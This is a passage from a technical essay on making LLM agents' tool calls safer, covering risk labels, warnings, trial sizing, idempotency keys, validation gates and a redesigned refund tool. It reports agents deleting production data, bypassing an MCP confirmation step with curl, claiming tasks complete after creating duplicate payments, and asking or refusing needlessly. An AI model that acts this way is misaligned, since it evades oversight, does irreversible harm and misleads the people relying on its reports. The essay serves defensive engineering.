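Some of these labels follow the standard's rules. Under MCP's advice on additive changes, a developer can mark a message-sending tool as non-destructive, as with the refund tool. Yao and colleagues count such a tool as destructive because nobody can take the message back.

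#### Does anything respond to them?

Yao and colleagues traced how 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits handle tool calls under their default settings. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. Some of these ask the user to approve every ordinary call anyway, and most of the others never ask. Only OpenAI's Codex CLI used the annotations to decide whether to ask, although VS Code skips its usual approval request for tools marked as read-only. In Qwen Code, a language model decides whether to ask.

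The researchers confirmed part of this by running a test server with a `delete_note` tool marked as destructive. When a user asked to delete an old note, the coding agent opencode and four toolkits deleted it without asking for approval. This did no harm because the user wanted the note gone, but the same settings would also allow a mistaken deletion.

Risk labels are stored in annotations, which are separate fields that the application reads, and Kovalenko and Redchych point out that these often never reach the model. Even an accurate label cannot prevent harm if neither the application nor the model uses it. A developer who wants the agent to know that a deletion is permanent should therefore also say so in the description.

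### The costs of caution

A warning that prevents a wrong refund may also delay many correct ones. The description "Nobody can reverse a refund" might lead a cautious agent to ask a manager before refunding a $5 payment, even though the shop requires approval only above $200. Stating the limit next to the warning should reduce these delays, because the agent could then issue refunds within the limit without asking.

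Agents sometimes ask for confirmation when they have been told not to. In one set of Kovalenko and Redchych's tasks, the user requests a cancellation and adds that there is no need to ask first. The original Qwen3-4B completed 31.9% of these tasks. After training on office tasks, it proceeded as instructed almost every time. The same training also led to more unconfirmed payments in the shop, but a developer who saw only the office results would consider it an improvement.

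The same choice arises in deciding how often an application should prompt the user. Yao and colleagues paired the destructive tools in their sample with 25 applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairs, a call could run without enforced approval. They calculated that this share would drop to 5.4% if every application prompted the user about every tool except those marked as read-only or non-destructive. But users would also see many more unnecessary prompts. Among tools that had looked risky but turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the application or server prompts the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

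People who see too many warnings may start approving them without reading. This would reduce the benefit, though perhaps not eliminate it. At present, users get a question in about 35% of the pairs with a destructive tool, and under the stricter rule they would get one in about 94%. If all pairs were equally common, the stricter rule would still catch more mistakes unless users became less than

35 / 94 ≈ 37%

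as likely to notice a mistake when asked. Nobody can tell from these figures how far attention would actually fall. Better labels would help here, since a harmless tool with a trustworthy read-only label would not trigger a question at all.

Agents can also respond to a warning by giving up. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of risky instructions that agents receive from third parties, counts this as excessive caution if the agent could have finished the task safely in another way. Stopping is reasonable if the agent needs the user's confirmation to continue. With the refund tool, for example, an agent that stops after a timeout should still report the problem to the payments team, because otherwise the customer may never get the money.

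### What an adequate trial would need

For example, a test of warnings alone could use the refund tool with one of four descriptions in each run, keeping the code, schema, system prompt and tasks the same.

| Version | Text after "Refunds an order." |
|---|---|
| Original | None |
| Filler | True but irrelevant sentences of about the same length as the warnings |
| Facts | "Every call makes a new payment. Nobody can reverse a refund." |
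| Facts and instructions | The same facts, plus "If a call times out, do not repeat it. Ask the payments team." |

The filler version is included because longer text might change an agent's behaviour regardless of its content. Comparing the last two versions would show whether agents can draw the right conclusion from a fact or need an instruction. A further version with a false warning would test whether accuracy matters. It mattered only slightly in the experiment with hostile requests.

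Most of the tasks should be ordinary. In some, the correct action is to issue a refund at once, so that the trial can detect needless questions and refusals. In others, the agent should ask first or make no payment. Some calls should time out after the payment has gone through and others before it, with the same message in both cases. The trial has to run in a disposable copy of the system, with simulated staff who can answer questions.

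The researchers should judge each run from the payment records and the execution trace rather than the agent's final message, since 219 refusals accompanied forbidden calls. The main outcome would be the share of runs with at least one harmful call. Researchers should separately record completed tasks, needless refusals, needless questions, the number of calls and the money lost. Without the amount lost, a duplicate payment of $5 would count the same as one of $5,000.

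*OpenSkillRisk* also separates agents that never notice a risk from those that notice it and act anyway. This distinction would help explain why a warning failed to reduce harmful calls. If agents overlook the warning, a developer could move or shorten it, but if they mention it and proceed, clearer wording is unlikely to be enough.

#### How many runs?

Harmful calls should be rare in ordinary use, so a trial has to be large. Let *p*₁ be the share of harmful runs without the warning and *p*₂ the share with it. The approximate number of runs needed for each version is

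*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 2% to 1%,

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300.

Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10% would take only about 200 runs for each version, while detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% would take about 23,500. This is one reason researchers so often test with attacks or deliberately difficult situations, in which failures are common enough to count. Results from such tests may not apply to ordinary work.

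The same formula shows why Kovalenko and Redchych's result for labels is inconclusive. If each unconfirmed call happened in a different task, 4.4% of tasks had one without labels and 3.5% had one with them. Detecting a difference that small reliably would take about 7,100 tasks for each version, and their study had 547.

Repeating a few tasks many times is not a full substitute for having many tasks, because an agent tends to make the same mistake whenever it meets the same situation. Suppose researchers reach 2,300 runs by repeating 100 tasks 23 times, and the outcomes of runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.1. The runs then contain about as much information as

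2,300 / (1 + 22 × 0.1) ≈ 720

independent ones. Using the same tasks with every description recovers part of this loss, since researchers can compare the versions task by task.

Four versions with 2,300 runs each would take 9,200 runs for one model, and more if the researchers correct for multiple comparisons. That is a lot but feasible, given that Cartagena and Teixeira collected 17,420 usable results across six models. A trial should likewise include several models, since a warning that helps an error-prone model may have no measurable effect on one that rarely errs.

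A trial of this size could also show whether the warnings make agents complete many fewer tasks. If agents complete 80% of tasks with or without a warning, about 2,200 runs for each version give an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of three percentage points or more, using a one-sided 5% test.

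## When is it better to build a constraint into the tool than to describe it?

The rewritten refund description includes an instruction not to repeat a call after a timeout. The shop could instead change the tool so that a repeated call doesn't issue a second refund. Software enforces this constraint, so it works even if the agent overlooks or forgets the instruction.

Written rules can still prevent most violations. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in over 98% of the episodes designed to provoke them when it had no policy, and in 13% to 15% when the policy was in its prompt. Having a separately trained model check each call cut this to about 8%, though the checker, being a model too, still makes mistakes.

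In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to tau-bench, the cancellation tool accepts any existing reservation, although the written policy forbids many cancellations. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) report in *Reason Less, Verify More* that in 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. They added four checks, called gates, written as ordinary programs. Before a change, a gate compares the proposed call with the database and either allows it or rejects it with a reason.

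The gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated. The gates helped agents complete tasks because a forbidden change often makes a task impossible to finish. They added little in the shop tasks, where the tools already check their own rules.

A program can also look up facts that the agent cannot see. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents that had the rules in their prompt but not the facts needed to apply them. The rules reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases. A server with access to the missing facts could check them before each call.

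The table lists the main designs.

| Design | Omitted fact it handles | Error that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted values and explicit units | Allowed values, formats and units | A permitted value is wrong for the task. |
| Errors that explain the correction | Input rules and preconditions | A wrong call succeeds. |
| Keys for retries | Whether repeating a call does more | The retry carries a new key. |
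| Dry run | Side effects and scope | The agent skips or misreads the preview. |
| Delayed deletion | Whether a change is final | Nobody notices in time. |
| Narrow permissions | Which systems and actions are off limits | The agent does harm within its permissions. |
| Confirmation by a person | Facts that only people know | The person approves without understanding. |

### Restricted values and schemas

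A tool can require an agent to state an assumption as a parameter, which the server can then check against its own records. Suppose `volumeDelete` had required an `environment` parameter, limited by the schema to `staging` or `production`. PocketOS's agent apparently believed it was deleting a staging volume, so it would presumably have sent `staging`. The server could then have rejected the call because the volume held production data.

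Units are harder to enforce. Renaming `amount` to `amount_cents` helps an agent that reads the name, but the server still cannot detect when an agent sends 40 to mean 40 dollars. Requiring two decimal places and a currency, as in `40.00 USD`, is safer because an agent that assumes cents and sends `4000` gets an error. The mistake still gets through if the agent adds the decimals and currency and sends `4000.00 USD`.

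In a March 2026 pilot study, *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral tested whether a schema works better than prose with the same content. They wrote one set of rules for each tool and generated three versions from it: ordinary prose, a strict schema, and the same schema with structured error messages that identified the faulty field. The agent had to diagnose software faults by searching logs, reading files and running tests, with a limit of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps per run.

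| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and structured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the input rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that did not suit the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Schemas reduced interface misuse by about a third, but semantic misuse more than tripled. A call that fails validation cannot count as semantic misuse, so this increase does not necessarily mean that schemas made the agent's choices worse. If the categories do not overlap, the three kinds of error add up to 6.86 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas, against an average limit of 7 steps. Almost every step went wrong in all three versions. The schema mostly replaced malformed calls with calls that were well-formed but useless.

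The pilot cannot show much more than that. It tested one compressed model with 0.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on eight tasks. The researchers scored 276 of the 288 runs and excluded the other 12, which timed out. No run succeeded, so the study cannot show whether schemas or better errors help an agent finish its work. The structured error messages made no difference here, but a more capable model might have used them.

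No one appears to have repeated this comparison with a capable model. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) followed it with 6,800 tasks, but tested three scripted programs instead of language models. Two repaired arguments to fit the schema and recovered from about half of the timeouts and interface changes, but all three completed 25% of tasks.

The closest evidence from stronger models compares different schemas. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same tools in up to 32 equivalent ways and tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Luna. Success ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the schema. Merging all the functions in a field into one tool lowered success by a median of 19 percentage points, while splitting tools did little harm. The form of a schema therefore matters, but this does not show that a schema works better than prose.

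### Errors that explain the correction

The facts in a good error message help more than its format does. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two models plan moves in 50 text adventure games. A program rejected invalid plans, and the model had four attempts in total. The table shows how many games each model won.

| Feedback on an invalid plan | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
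|---|---|---|
| The original error | 28% | 16% |
| Which command failed | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus up to 12 allowed commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same facts in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from listing the allowed commands. For a refund tool, the equivalent would be an error that lists which items in the order are still refundable. For deletions, such a list could be dangerous, because an agent that mistypes a volume's ID and gets back ten valid ones can easily send a valid request to delete the wrong volume.

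Advice in an error message can also cause harm if it ignores side effects. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) added short instructions to the error messages given to 13 open models. On one benchmark of tool failures, this raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. After a temporary failure, they told the models that "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." Doing so could repeat a refund that has already gone through, so Woo and colleagues restrict this advice to calls that are safe to repeat, though their software cannot check which calls are safe.

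### Keys that make retries safe

An idempotency key is a label that the caller attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the server returns the first result and does not act again. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) had agents do everyday work on six simulated services, such as charging customers and announcing software releases. In each run, one call could fail in a chosen way, and a ledger recorded every effect. Li compared the original tools, only a few of which accepted keys, with a version in which every tool accepted them unless repeating its calls was already harmless.

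| Fault | Runs with a duplicate, original tools | With keys |
|---|---|---|
| The call worked, but the reply timed out | 9% | 4% |
| The call worked, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| The call timed out and took effect 90 seconds later | 61% | 9% |
| A batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Across all faulty runs, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The four models compared, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, attached a key in 98% of the runs with keys.

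In a separate test, Li added only a warning that a call was not idempotent. Duplicates went from 22% to 24% in 216 matched runs, so the warning had no visible benefit. But every task already asked for each action to happen exactly once, so the warning may have added little. Removing that request raised duplicates from 12% to 22% for faults that an agent could resolve by checking what had happened, so instructions evidently do help in such cases.

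No instruction to check first can make an agent both finish the task and avoid every duplicate if a request may still be on its way. Li proves this by comparing two situations. In one, the request is lost. In the other, it takes effect after a delay *δ*. Let *T* be the longest the agent takes to finish the task when the request is lost, and *λ* the time before a completed action becomes visible. If

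*δ* > *T* + *λ*,

the agent sees the same thing in both situations until it sends the request again. It has to send it again to finish the task in the first situation, so it creates a duplicate in the second. An agent can avoid the duplicate by stopping and asking someone, as the rewritten refund description advises, but it then cannot finish alone.

Waiting longer before checking is a poor substitute for keys unless the service guarantees a short maximum delay. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, assuming a maximum of one hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes. When software attached keys automatically, 6% of runs had duplicates and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

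A key works only if the retry carries the same one. Li found no duplicates among 432 retries that reused the original key. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of 56 retries created a duplicate, and both retries with a changed key did. Software can avoid these errors by choosing the key itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it as

*k* = hash(agent, action, contents, time period).

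The software must save this key and reuse it. With five-minute periods, if it recomputes the key for a retry one minute later, the retry has a 1 in 5 chance of falling in the next period and getting a new key. Conversely, two genuine refunds with the same contents in one period would share a key, and the customer would receive only one of them.

### Previews, delays, permissions and people

A dry run of `volumeDelete` could have shown that the call would delete a production volume and all its backups. An agent may skip an optional preview, so a tool can require a code that only the preview supplies. But extra steps can also make agents fail. Liu and colleagues found that most open models failed when one action required opening a transaction, setting each argument in a separate call and then committing. A preview followed by one confirming call is simpler and may cause fewer failures.

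A delay, such as the 48 hours Railway added to deletions through its API, gives people time to reverse a change before it becomes permanent, but only if somebody notices the mistake. The agent may not notice it. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had created a duplicate. The server should therefore notify the data's owner directly.

Narrow permissions, such as a token that works only in staging, limit what an agent can do and where, even if the agent does not know those limits. But a staging token does not stop an agent from deleting one staging volume when it meant to delete another.

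Some facts are known only to people, such as whether a customer agreed to a replacement instead of a refund. A confirmation step can bring in this knowledge, but *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that users may not understand what they are approving. Most people would understand very little from a request to approve the deletion of volume `3d2c42fb-...`. The server should look up the details first and ask for approval to delete "the production database and its backups".

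### The case for signals over prose

*Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (Gaikwad, 2026) collects many of these designs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The official copy, on the IETF's Datatracker, is version 01, dated 30 June 2026, and expires on 1 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The draft is one person's submission and has not entered any of the IETF's publication streams. Even if the IETF published it, it would be informational advice, not a standard.

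Gaikwad argues that models follow sentences such as "call this carefully" inconsistently, and that APIs should express the same intent in a field or flag. For example, an error would include `retryable: false`, and a dangerous operation would have a label marking it as needing confirmation. The draft also recommends idempotency keys, dry runs and narrow, short-lived credentials, but it still asks developers to state side effects in the description.

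The draft reports no experiment that compares flags with sentences, and Ray and Goyal's models did about as well with prose as with labelled fields. Flags have a clearer advantage when an ordinary program reads them, because the program can hold back a call without relying on the model's judgement. But a flag is only a description until somebody writes that program, and most of the applications that Yao and colleagues traced did nothing with MCP's warning label for destructive tools.

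Flags in error messages also cannot help if the message does not arrive in time. In the $80 refund, the payment went through but the reply came too late, so the agent would not have seen a `retryable` field. An idempotency key would have prevented the second payment because the agent sends it with the request, so it works even without a reply.

### Finding a tool's effects in its code

All these designs assume that somebody knows what the tool does. Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, propose to work this out from the code instead of trusting the documentation. Their example is a `write_file` tool whose description mentions only writing to a file. Its code also sends usage statistics over the network. Their method has four steps:

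1. A program traces every path through the tool's code and lists the effects it finds, such as writing files or opening network connections. Unlike the detectors that ask a language model to compare code with a description, it gives the same answer every time.
2. The tool's server sends this list, called a synopsis, to the agent's application.
3. Before each call, the application compares the synopsis with the user's policy. It can block the call or send limits with it, such as allowing writes only in the project folder.
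4. Small sandboxes around the file and network operations in the tool's code enforce these limits while the tool runs.

The tool's developer has to add the sandboxes, and the code analysis checks that none are missing. A full system would also need proof that the server is running the analysed code.

The researchers replayed three recorded sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version. In one session, an agent published a project that contained a secret key only in the harmful version.

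| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and sandboxes for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three sessions illustrate the idea but are too few to measure how often it works. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, which is easier to analyse than Python or JavaScript. It also assumes that a correct policy already exists.

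This approach could reveal that the PDF converter secretly uploads files, which an agent could never discover by using it. It would reveal much less about `issue_refund`, because the analysis stops where the code calls an outside web service. The synopsis would list a network connection but not mention that the payment is irreversible.

### What constraints miss

A program can check only what someone has written it to check. Ray and Goyal also gave Qwen 15 programming tasks, each with one visible test. One faulty answer passed its visible test, so the checking program reported no error for the model to correct. Having someone in the company who knows the danger is not enough either. At least one Railway employee knew of it before PocketOS lost its data.

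Blocking a wrong action does not make the agent choose the right one. On the tasks where Reddy and colleagues' gates rejected at least one call, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so it still failed about two thirds of the time. A badly written rule also blocks good calls, and the agent cannot ignore it as it might ignore a mistaken sentence in a description. All 161 of one gate's rejections were correct, but only 5% of another's were.

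A safeguard can also make an agent less careful. Li tested software that checked for an existing result before each retry and told the model about the check. GPT-6 Sol then asked a human in 3% of the runs with a delayed request, down from 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The software could not detect requests that were still on their way, but its message suggested that retrying was safe.

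An agent may also reach the same system by another route. A confirmation step in an MCP server does nothing if the agent can send the request with `curl`, as PocketOS's agent did. A constraint is therefore safest in the service that carries out the action, because every request passes through it.

A developer should build a rule into the tool if software can check it from the call and the available records, if it has few legitimate exceptions, and if a mistake would do harm before anyone could correct it. "An item can be refunded only once" meets all three conditions. "Refund customers who have a reasonable complaint" belongs in the instructions because it doesn't meet all three.

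### The refund tool, redesigned

The old tool was `issue_refund(order_id, amount)`. The new one is `issue_refund(order_id, item_ids)`, where the agent specifies which items to refund and the server does the rest:

1. It looks up what the customer paid for those items.
2. It records the items as refunded in a single database operation. If an item already has a refund, it returns that refund's details and creates nothing new.
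3. If the total refunded on the order would exceed $200, it waits for a manager to approve the refund in the shop's own system. Using the order's total stops an agent from splitting a $300 refund into three calls of $100.
4. It holds the payment for 30 minutes, during which staff can cancel it.
5. It sends the payment to the payment company with a key based on the refund's number, and reuses this key if it has to try again.

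Suppose the $40 is for a lamp the customer returned. In the first run, the agent sent 40 and the customer received 40 cents. Now the agent sends the lamp's ID and the server looks up the price. The agent can't get the unit wrong because it no longer sends an amount.

In the second run, the agent repeated the call after a timeout and paid $80. The repeated call now returns the existing refund, even if the agent has no record of the first attempt. If the connection between the shop and the payment company fails instead, the key prevents a second payment as long as the company still recognises it when the server retries.

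The agent must also not have the payment company's credentials, or it could bypass the tool. The developers must get the units right in their own code, because a mistake there would affect every refund.

The design makes some legitimate payments harder. For example, a $15 apology payment for a late delivery does not correspond to any item, so a staff member has to make it.

The agent can still choose the wrong item. If the order also contains a $90 chair that the customer kept, and the agent refunds the chair instead of the lamp, the shop pays $50 too much. The call is valid, and the refund is below the approval limit and paid only once. The server could require a record that the chair had come back to the warehouse, but it would then also refuse to refund a customer who was told to throw away a chair that arrived broken.
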